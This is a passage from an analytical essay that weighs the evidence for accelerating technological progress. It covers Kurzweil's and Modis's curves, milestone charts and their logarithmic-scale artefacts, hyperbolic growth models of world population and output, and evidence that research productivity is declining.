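Kurzweil's most persistent critic is the forecaster Theodore Modis. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accuses him of neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. But Modis's main objection is that real growth always follows S-curves. He writes in a heading of *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that there are no exponentials at all.

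The formula for the logistic curve shows how long it can pass for an exponential. If E is the exponential it starts from and K the ceiling, the logistic curve is

L = E / (1 + E/K)

If s is the share of the ceiling reached so far, L/K, then E/L = 1/(1 − s). The table below applies this formula to a quantity that has a ceiling of 1,000 and at first doubles every year.

| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic curve | Exponential curve | Exponential is higher by | Years since 1 per cent |
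|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.1 | 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6 | 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 111 | 11% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 250 | 333 | 33% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 100% | 6.6 |

Ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference between the curves until they reach about a tenth of the ceiling. The curves are even harder to tell apart on a chart like Kurzweil's, which covers more than sixteen powers of ten. A gap of 33 per cent takes up less than 1 per cent of its height, and a factor of two less than 2 per cent. A line can therefore look straight until growth has slowed by half.

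Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, uses the same arithmetic to predict a limit. At about 13 per cent of the ceiling, the exponential is 15 per cent too high, a gap he considers hard to overlook. He places the "knee" of the curve, where growth begins to look explosive, at 10 to 13 per cent of the ceiling, so a process at its knee can grow roughly tenfold before reaching the ceiling.

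The arithmetic is right, but using it requires knowing that the process has reached its knee. A quantity at a thousandth of its ceiling also looks exponential, and it can still grow a thousandfold. Someone who decided in 2005 that computing per dollar was at its knee would have expected it to grow at most tenfold from there, but Kurzweil's figures show an 11,200-fold increase.

A confident forecast of a plateau fails for the same reason as a confident forecast of endless growth. Two quantities might start on the same exponential, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. When the first reaches 50, the second is at 52.4, so a 5 per cent error in the data would hide the tenfold difference between the ceilings. Just over four years later they reach 500 and 909, but by then a forecast is much less useful.

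Fisher and Severini recount that Modis ran into this difficulty when he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising. Modis had called his estimate notional and warned that new data could change it. Internet use is also an easy case, because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Nobody knows the ceiling for computing power per dollar, let alone for technology as a whole.

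Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, and he told Modis that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off. In 2001 he wrote that the physical limits of matter and energy would not become important until after the twenty-first century. Even a visible bend in the curve would not settle their disagreement, because it could mark either the approach of a final ceiling or a pause before the next technology takes over.

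### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini think that the two men share a weakness. Each fits one type of curve to very different processes and treats it as a law of history, and so assumes what his model is supposed to explain. In the wider dispute over AI, they call people who expect it to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They say the two camps differ in their non-technical assumptions about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation tends to speed up or stall.

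They think the last question depends on whether innovation outpaces bottlenecks. Progress accelerates if each innovation makes the next ones easier and people clear bottlenecks faster than new ones appear. It stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than people can clear them, and it keeps a steady pace if the two stay in balance. Kurzweil has to assume that innovation will keep outpacing bottlenecks.

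The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations and instead used surveys of AI experts to estimate when machines would match human intelligence. Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys also reflect Kurzweil's ideas, because many respondents may already have believed in something like his curve. They have no direct measure of this, but the surveys had low response rates and drew heavily on conferences the pollsters ran.

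More of Kurzweil's case can be checked than their argument implies, including whether doubling times are still shrinking, whether a successor to the transistor has arrived, and whether faster computers shorten vaccine development.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in rapid progress can help bring it about, because companies and governments that expect transformative AI race to build it first. This fits Kurzweil's model, in which rising investment raises the growth rate. If enough people believe in acceleration, they could produce it for as long as they can keep increasing their spending.

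## Charts that count milestones in history

Kurzweil also supports his law of accelerating returns with charts that do not depend on the price of computing. He lists major turning points from the origin of life, or even of the galaxy, to the computer, and measures the time between each event and the next. He then plots each gap against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of decades. If the line reflects what happened, acceleration began long before technology, and computers are its latest stage.

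### Three sets of turning points

Kurzweil printed several of these charts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One combines fifteen lists of events, so it depends less on any one person's choices. Fisher and Severini point out that much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis, the forecaster who rejects his conclusions.

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected thirteen lists, including lists from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and Modis himself. He sorted their 302 dates into periods that grow longer towards the past and treated each cluster of dates as one event. This gave him 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

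Modis wanted to measure how complex the world had become, although he admitted that nobody had a practical way of doing so. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so that the complexity each one adds is

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the gap to the next. "Complexity" is therefore just another name for the inverse of the gap. This has odd results. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years earlier than he had expected, and so has to raise the amount of complexity that the internet added 28 years before.

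The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of twenty milestones, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the number of milestones per year, which is one divided by the number of years between one milestone and the next, so acceleration appears on his chart as a rising curve.

### A hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029

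Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one type of equation to both Modis's and Panov's milestones. If y is the number of milestones per year, t the year, and T the year in which the formula goes to infinity, the equation is

y = C / (T − t)^β

| Series | Milestones | C | β | T | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 27 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 99.89% |
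| Panov | 20 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 99.91% |

Kurzweil does not make clear where the events on his best-known chart come from, so Korotayev used a version of Modis's list, without the Big Bang, that Kurzweil had reprinted. β is almost exactly 1 in both series, so the growth is hyperbolic. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, although exponential growth never reaches infinity.

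In Modis's series, the gap to the next milestone is about half the time left until 2029. Milestones came roughly once a millennium around the year 29 and once a century around 1829.

The 99.89 per cent fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates cover eight powers of ten and even huge errors hardly affect the score. The equation puts the milestone after the first stone tools about 1.1 million years later, but Modis's list puts it more than 1.6 million years later. The date of 2029 depends on the last few entries, because moving T by thirty years makes no visible difference to the fit for an event 2 million years ago but a large difference for one in 1950.

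Korotayev thinks the date is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change will fall, and he does not expect progress to become infinitely fast. One of his reasons is that world population followed a similar hyperbola only until the early 1970s.

### The same line from a steady history

Kevin Kelly raised the main objection to these charts in The Technium. He wrote that on any chart with two logarithmic axes, the point where growth seems to become infinite will always be "just about now". The horizontal axis gives as much room to the period from 10 to 100 years ago as to the period from 1 billion to 10 billion years ago, so anyone who spaces events evenly along it must choose the same number from each period.

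Suppose equally important events had happened every ten years for the past 10 billion years, so history never sped up. Someone then lists one event for each power of ten.

| Age of the event | Gap to the next event on the list | Events left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 9 billion years | about 900 million |
| 1 billion years | 900 million years | about 90 million |
| 100 million years | 90 million years | about 9 million |
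| 10 million years | 9 million years | about 900,000 |
| 1 million years | 900,000 years | about 90,000 |
| 100,000 years | 90,000 years | about 9,000 |
| 10,000 years | 9,000 years | 899 |
| 1,000 years | 900 years | 89 |
| 100 years | 90 years | 8 |

Every gap is 90 per cent of the event's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. If t is the year of the event and T is the year the person draws up the list, the gap is 0.9 × (T − t) and the number of listed events per year is 1.11 / (T − t), which is Korotayev's equation with β equal to 1. The apparent acceleration comes entirely from the events left out. Listing more events for each power of ten would only change the constant C.

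The events do not need to be evenly spaced. The gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, so recent events must have short gaps, while old ones usually have long gaps. A list as long as Modis's, with dates drawn at random from a logarithmic scale, would on average score about 96 per cent on Korotayev's measure of fit.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber notes that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within the next few decades, and asks whether this is only a by-product of human memory. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he suggests that both individuals and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. He adds that this may be why people in every age have prophesied an imminent end.

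The journalist Kevin Drum raised another problem in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), asking why the singularity was still forty years away when Kurzweil's line, extended to the present, seemed to make it imminent. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a chart with two logarithmic axes. He also explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that he used "singularity" to mean something like the horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity. Both replies are reasonable, but if the line can't validly be extended, it isn't evidence about the future.

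Someone who made such a list in 1900 would probably have arrived at a date close to 1900. The recent entries might have been the steam engine, the railways and telegraph of the 1830s, and the telephone and electric light of the 1870s. Modis, writing a century later, lists no milestones between the industrial revolution, which he dates to about 1775, and the modern physics of 1900. Henry Adams did something similar in 1909, dividing history into ever shorter phases, the last of which ended in 1921.

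Cutting Modis's list off at 1900 does not have this effect. With β fixed at 1, the remaining milestones still give a best-fitting date of about 2033. The equation then puts the next two milestones in about 1967 and 2001, not far from the 1950 and 1995 on his list. This is not a fair test of prediction, because Modis chose the events on both sides of 1900 with the same hindsight. A fair test would need a list that someone wrote in 1900.

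### Choosing and merging events

Sagan's list shows how strongly a compiler's time scale can affect the spacing of events. He compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for about 475 years. His last eleven entries, which begin 4,800 years ago with the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt, are 400 to 500 years apart, or about one second on his calendar, so the list shows no acceleration since then. Modis thought the calendar had distorted the spacing, and he was surely right. But his own periods lengthen logarithmically towards the past, which favours the spacing that produces a straight line.

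Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and it had a single entry for the whole century. Modis added his own list partly to fill this gap. The choice of the most recent milestones therefore depends mainly on his judgement, and those milestones largely determine the date of the supposed singularity.

Merging several events into one milestone also changes the gaps between milestones. Modis's milestone for 1950 combines nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Listed separately, the transistor (1947), DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) would be six and four years apart. The combined milestone is 45 years before the next one, the internet. Another combines the first dinosaurs, mammals and birds, which Sagan's list spreads over 130 million years. The calculation requires deciding whether these two clusters are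 equally important, and there is no obvious way to do that.

### Do separate lists agree?

Korotayev also had doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones. He began to take the charts seriously when he found that Modis's and Panov's lists gave almost the same equation. The two men had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were Russian works, while Modis used only Western ones. Korotayev found only one milestone, the origin of life, with more or less the same name and date in both lists, and hardly any matches in the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago.

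This is good evidence that neither Modis nor Panov arranged his dates to produce a hyperbola, but much weaker evidence that history followed one. If there were a real series of turning points, two careful people should find many of the same events. Modis and Panov mostly chose different events and spaced them in the same way, as one would expect if the regularity came from how people summarize the past. They also wrote at almost the same time, so any tendency to favour recent events would have given them similar dates for the singularity.

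Other lists agree less well. When Modis applied his method to thirteen evolutionary transitions from a book by Richard Coren, complexity grew fastest around 1860, compared with around 1990 in his own data. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" but conceded that the agreement must be partly luck. A difference of 130 years is tiny compared with the age of the universe but far too large for a forecast about the present century.

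Modis's lists are also not all independent. He acknowledged that the first twelve lists had influenced his own. For the 2025 version, he added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which was presumably trained on many existing lists of this kind. He also showed eminent scientists his existing list before asking them to suggest additions.

Modis has raised the memory objection himself. He recalls a woman telling him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He answers that people do not forget the greatest events. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that this period is too short for people to have forgotten a major one. He may be right about forgetting, but recent centuries offer too many candidate milestones,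 and six dates are little data for fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters.

### Modis's test of his own forecast

In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his milestones, measuring time by each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. Under the exponential curve, each gap is 47 per cent as long as the one before. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, although Modis calls it exponential. Under the logistic curve, the pace of change has already peaked, and the next gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years. The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential, but Modis warned that these figures left out several sources of error.

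Modis originally expected the next logistic milestone around 2038. He later counted the 38 years from the last milestone, in 1995, which gives 2033. Counted the same way, the exponential version predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he reported that none of the three had appeared and concluded that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he says that five are now missing, including those expected in 2020 and 2021.

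He then accepted AI as a milestone of 2023, which makes the latest gap between milestones 28 years. That is about twice as long as the exponential curve predicted and ten years shorter than the logistic curve predicted. By his own count, the logistic curve was closer but still not accurate. His revised curve peaks at about the time of AI, with the next milestone around 2050.

The result depends on Modis's decision that nothing between 1995 and 2023 was important enough to count as a milestone. He dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects, which leaves a good deal of freedom in choosing the date. A supporter of the exponential version could pick the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and the first large language models, and date them close to 2008, 2015 and 2018. The logistic forecast is just as easy to satisfy. For 2033, Modis suggested a cluster of advances in AI, robotics,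 nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. He also noted that the next two dates, 2033 and 2078, might fit the future milestones on Boyer's list, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear.

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, calls his method a heuristic indicator and the assumption that milestones are equally important a simplification. Both descriptions are fair, but an indicator this loose cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. To find out, researchers need something they can measure without first deciding which events matter, such as population or economic output.

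## Ten thousand years of population and output

Scholars have estimated world population and output for the past ten thousand years and more, and their figures are the best quantitative evidence that growth has accelerated in the strict sense. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled series for world population and for gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. They imply these average growth rates:

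| Period | Output growth per year | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% | 0.16% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.52% | 0.46% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.84% | 0.41% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 0.79% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 0.93% |
| 1950 to 1970 | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 1970 to 1990 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
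| 1990 to 2019 | 3.4% | 1.3% |

Output grew about a hundred times faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in antiquity, so no single exponential fits the whole record. But growth was no faster in the first millennium AD than in the ten thousand years before it, and it has been slower since 1970 than in the 1950s and 1960s. People who accept these figures still disagree about whether any single curve fits them and, if so, whether it still holds.

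### A formula with an end date

Most of the debate is about one formula. If y is the size of the population or the economy and g its growth rate, then

g = s × y^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, which is exponential growth. If B is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate. Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic, so y reaches infinity at a finite date.

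The date is easy to work out. When y grows by 1 per cent, y^B grows by about B per cent, so the growth rate itself grows at the rate Bg. Its yearly increase is therefore B × g². It follows that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. Starting from today's value, it reaches zero, and g becomes infinite, after

T = 1 / (B × g)

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output is about 0.55. If output is growing at 3 per cent a year, the remaining time is 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

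| Output (start = 1) | Years elapsed | Growth rate | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 60.6 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 4.4% | 41.4 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 6.4% | 28.3 |
| 8 | 41.3 | 9.4% | 19.3 |
| 32 | 51.6 | 20% | 9.0 |
| 1,024 | 59.3 | 136% | 1.3 |

The 61 years are not a forecast. The formula assumes that growth will speed up, so it gives an end date for any growing economy, whether or not its growth is speeding up. If growth stays at 3 per cent, the calculation will give 61 years again next year, and the end date will be a year later every year. World output grew by 4.9 per cent a year in the 1960s, which would have put the end date at about 2002.

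### More people, more ideas

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. Roodman summarizes their reasoning. If two populations each grow exponentially at the same rate, their total grows at that rate too, so exponential growth doesn't require people to affect one another. But real people compete for resources and copy one another's inventions, and how often they do so depends on the size of the population. The researchers therefore let the growth rate depend on it too. Their curve, with B close to 1, reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

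They probably chose the exact day as a joke, but the curve stopped matching the actual population long before then. A curve that started from the 3 billion people of 1960, with B equal to 1 and an end date in 2026, would have passed 25 billion by 2019. The world had 7.6 billion people that year. Population growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and then fallen by half.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out why growth might be proportional to population for most of history. An invention costs the same however many people use it, and in his model each person is equally likely to make one. Technology A therefore improves at a rate proportional to population p:

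growth rate of A = r × p

Kremer adds an assumption from Malthus. When better technology raises incomes, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to subsistence. Because land is limited, each extra worker adds less than the last, so output is A × p^a, with a below 1, and income per person is A / p^(1−a). If income stays constant, A must grow 1 − a times as fast as population. Hence

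growth rate of p = r × p / (1 − a)

This is the hyperbolic formula with B equal to 1. A larger population has more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. If land's share of output, 1 − a, is a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people.

The mechanism applies to the world as a whole, not to single countries, since a country like Belgium can use inventions from anywhere. But it implies that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with larger populations should have had faster growth in technology and population, and Kremer found that they did. This is better evidence of cause than a well-fitting curve, though there are only a handful of such societies to compare.

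Kremer's simple model fits the data only loosely over time. In his data, population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 500 BC. It did not grow that fast again until after AD 1000, although by then there were five times as many people. The model also could not produce the slowdown after the 1960s, so he let population adjust gradually, which allows incomes to rise, and assumed that people above a certain income have fewer children.

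Growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. Kremer considers an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so a constant number of inventors improves technology at a falling rate. The population growth rate is still proportional to about the two-thirds power of population. B is lower, but it stays above 0 as long as extra output leads to a larger population.

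### Hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explained the same kind of record with three exponential "growth modes" (hunting, farming and industry) instead of a hyperbola. The modes fit two million years of world product well. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied output by a few hundred.

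The growth rate of a sum of exponentials rises as its fastest-growing part takes over, as with the average performance of two unequal technologies, but this can take a long time. Suppose one activity makes up 99.9 per cent of an economy and grows by 0.1 per cent a year, while another makes up the rest and grows by 1 per cent. For centuries the economy's growth rate barely rises. After about 770 years the second activity overtakes the first, and total growth then settles at nearly 1 per cent unless a third, faster activity appears.

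Hanson projected that a new mode might begin within a century and double the economy every two weeks or less. He rightly called the evidence weak, since three modes provide only two transitions from which to predict the next. The model also can't explain what would start a new mode. Unlike the hyperbola, though, it allows for long periods of steady growth.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that Hanson's projection from separate modes and the hyperbola both suggest a dramatic acceleration this century, followed before long by some physical limit. A new mode with a doubling time of two years could go through twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, in forty years. But the hyperbola gives a reason for further acceleration, while Hanson has to assume that future transitions will resemble past ones.

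### Roodman's simulated histories

Earlier researchers mostly fitted smooth curves and treated departures from them as errors. Roodman wanted a model in which an epidemic or a lucky invention changes the course of later growth. He set the growth rate roughly equal to s × y^B, plus a constant that allows for decay, plus a random shock at every moment. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories.

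His preferred data run from 10,000 BC, when he estimates output at $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. They give a B of 0.552 (standard error 0.049), and most of the real observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. A statistical test strongly rejects constant exponential growth. Starting from 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that a path never reaches it is about 1 in 10^69. With other choices of data, the median date falls between 2041 and 2073.

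Those probabilities assume that the model is correct. The year 2047 is also much sooner than the 61-year calculation suggests, because Roodman's fitted formula includes an acceleration that had not happened by 2019. The formula implies that output should have been growing by about 7 per cent a year at that point, but it was growing by about 3 per cent.

Roodman also tested the model on history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for general readers, he describes fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. He repeated the test after adding each new observation, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three given observations in a row would all be that high only once in a thousand times. The observations since 1990 were low compared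 with the simulations. The model therefore underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

Roodman's model does worse over longer periods. When he ran it from a starting point a million years ago, it gave a 98 per cent chance that the economy would never take off. He suggests that humanity may have been lucky, or that the model leaves out something important. The second explanation is much more likely, since the model has no Malthusian link between income and population, and it applies the same constants to people before and after they had language.

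Roodman argues more generally that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people reinvest enough to double everything, doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If they then invest four times as much as before, every input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Each round multiplies output by more than the last. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in Robert Solow's standard growth model of the 1950s, because technology in that model improves at a fixed rate that output does not affect.

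Roodman is right that Solow's model assumes steady growth without explaining it. But in Roodman's example, as in Kurzweil's model, the result depends on how strong the feedback is.

### One curve or a few jumps?

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed this literature in 2020, doubted that the data could support any of these curves. Population figures from before modern censuses are largely guesses. Even in the 1970s, experts' estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. When Garfinkel fitted the formula to world population up to 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth.

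Output figures for early periods are even less reliable. Roodman set income per person in 10,000 BC at 400 dollars a year, a standard estimate of subsistence, and filled many later gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, the early part of his output series mostly tracks population. It shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

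Roodman tested how much such errors matter by scaling the early figures up or down, the oldest by a factor of about 2.7 and recent ones hardly at all. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of infinity moved by only a few years. This suggests that consistently overcounting or undercounting ancient people would not change his result much. The test does not rule out errors that vary from century to century, which could hide real jumps or create false ones.

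Garfinkel thought it at least as plausible that growth had jumped a few times. Foragers could not accumulate much capital because they kept moving. Farmers could, but they depended on plants and animals for energy, while industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research. Studies that use radiocarbon dates to trace ancient populations suggest that farming brought separate surges in different regions, though he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for this question. He also noted that potatoes and maize from the Americas helped raise population after 1500, a boost that may have been a one-off.

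Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the smoother view, replied by comparing growth over two long periods. Output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before. In Roodman's figures, it grew only 49-fold, and Christiano did not believe the estimates could be that far off. Growth must therefore have sped up between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

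The argument is strong but not conclusive, as Christiano acknowledged. If the figure for AD 1 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, growth at the same rate would have raised output roughly a hundredfold in the earlier period. Given the quality of the data, 49-fold and a hundredfold are not far apart. Much of the case for acceleration before 1500 therefore depends on how many people were alive in AD 1.

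Christiano also objected that a long list of differences between farmers and factory workers does not explain a sudden jump. If seven things raise growth, and each changes at its own time, total growth should rise gradually. Garfinkel answered that the changes came within the same few centuries and that one could set off another. On one account of the industrial revolution, trade raised English wages, the higher wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines led to more invention. He admitted that such stories never fully explain the timing.

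Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, under which growth is strictly proportional to size. But a B of 0.55 also produces acceleration and an infinite value at a finite date, so the question is whether B exceeds 0. Roodman is right about this, and his point answers much of the critique. It doesn't answer the result for the years before 1700, which is compatible both with a B of 0 and with a B only slightly below Roodman's estimate.

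Roodman also complained that people were judging fit by eye. Any curve fits any data if every difference between them can be called an error. A proper test has to state how the errors should behave, for instance that a value above the curve should not make the next one more likely to be above it. His own model fails this test, as the run of surprises from 1820 to 1913 shows. He accepted that growth might come in episodes, but nobody had yet stated that account precisely enough to test it in the same way. He added that the data are so poor that elaborate statistics might be no more informative than verbal argument.

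By the end of the exchange, the two sides' views were closer than their models. Christiano thought that growth sometimes accelerates, at intervals that depend on how fast the economy is already doubling, and that it might do so again soon. Garfinkel thought that people might not know the pattern. Neither treated a date such as 2047 as a prediction, and both thought another acceleration was possible.

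### The break around 1960

World output grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. With a B of 0.55, this should have more than tripled the growth rate. Instead, it fell from 4.9 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3.5 per cent in the 2010s.

The most likely reason is that people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Women had five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. This change, which demographers call the demographic transition, broke the feedback loop that Kremer described. A larger population could still produce more ideas, and those ideas could still raise output, but higher output no longer increased the population.

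This also explains why the richest economies grew so steadily. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the argument with models in which new ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires a steadily growing population of inventors. If output also makes the population grow faster, progress accelerates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, likewise concludes that one theory can account for both ten thousand years of acceleration and 150 years of nearly constant growth in income per person in the leading economies. The only thing that has to change in the modern period is how families respond to wealth.

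One interpretation of the break is that the pattern is over. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* commented that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point, and that there is little to gain from pondering why this one did. Saplings and young companies also grow fast until something limits them. The other interpretation is that growth has lost a feedback loop that machines could restore. If machines can do the work of researchers and factory workers, an economy can again turn output into more inventors by building them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* raises this possibility and notes that human births alone could hardly support doubling times much shorter than ten to twenty years.

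The second reading explains more because it identifies the link that broke, but its prediction depends on machines fully automating both research and the production of goods. Cold Takes reports that most growth models imply explosive growth if that happens. Population history cannot show whether it will, and measurements of how far AI speeds up its own research are more relevant. There is also little reason to expect a B of 0.55 in such an economy, because that number comes mainly from societies in which a new worker took fifteen or twenty years to grow up. A factory or data centre can add machines much faster, at least until it runs short of energy or materials.

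Resource shortages could also reverse the feedback. Roodman simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it grows. Output took off and then fell almost to zero, because faster growth exhausted the resources sooner. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people in the simulation never change their behaviour. But it illustrates why he takes the infinities in his model as a sign of instability rather than a forecast of limitless wealth.

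### Can output stand in for technology?

Output is a better measure of technology in some periods than in others. Before about 1800, most people lived near subsistence, and better methods mainly increased the population. If Kremer's assumptions hold, technology improved about a third as fast as population grew, or roughly 0.015 per cent a year in the first millennium AD and 0.05 per cent between 1500 and 1700. These estimates are indirect, and a change in climate or disease could have altered population without any change in technology.

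After 1800, world output reflects more than technology. It also rises when there are more workers, when companies build more factories, and when poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use. China's growth since 1980 added a great deal to world output, but much of it came from catching up. Price statistics also measure new products poorly. One long-run series, by the economist Brad DeLong, includes an extra fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this out because goods had surely improved before 1800 too, and nobody could say by how much.

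Income per person in a leading economy comes closer to measuring technology at the frontier. In the United States it has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and the growth rate has shown little sign of a lasting rise or fall. This is at least thirty times the estimated rates of technological growth before 1700. On this measure, technological progress accelerated between the early modern period and the nineteenth century but has not accelerated since.

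Total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain, is a still closer measure of technology. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that it rises by roughly fixed amounts, not by fixed percentages. In the hyperbolic formula, that means a B of −1, so the growth rate falls as productivity rises. For the more distant past, Philippon's model suggests that the yearly gains were steady except for increases around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This resembles Garfinkel's few jumps more than Roodman's curve. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) again found additive growth across countries and periods, and found that professional forecasts matched it. If these papers are right, productivity in the leading economies has not even kept up exponential growth between jumps, and any return to acceleration would need another jump.

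## Evidence that progress is slowing or costs more to keep up

Productivity figures measure how fast technology advances, but not how much work each advance takes. If companies and governments have to keep hiring more researchers to get the same growth, progress becomes more expensive without any change in these figures.

### Growth per researcher

Economists measure this cost with research productivity, the growth rate that each researcher achieves:

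growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated research productivity for several industries and for the whole American economy. They divided research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers to get the effective number of researchers. A company that spends $100 million on research when such a worker earns $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes to equipment. For output, they used the growth rate of whatever people in the field were trying to improve. In medicine, they also counted new drugs.

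| Field | Output | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Drugs | New compounds approved | −3.5% | 20 years |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | −5.1% | 14 years |

Chips are the clearest case. Their density grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep up that pace. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have risen by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1960, and sustaining that growth has also taken more and more research.

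The results for medicine are more mixed. Bloom and his co-authors compared the number of clinical trials with the years of life that patients gained. For each breast cancer trial, patients gained about 16 extra years of life per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but less than one by 2006. However, the productivity of cancer research had risen in the decade before this decline, so research productivity does not always fall.

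Across the whole economy, the effective number of researchers has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while their productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth must therefore have fallen to 23/41, or 56 per cent, of its earlier rate.

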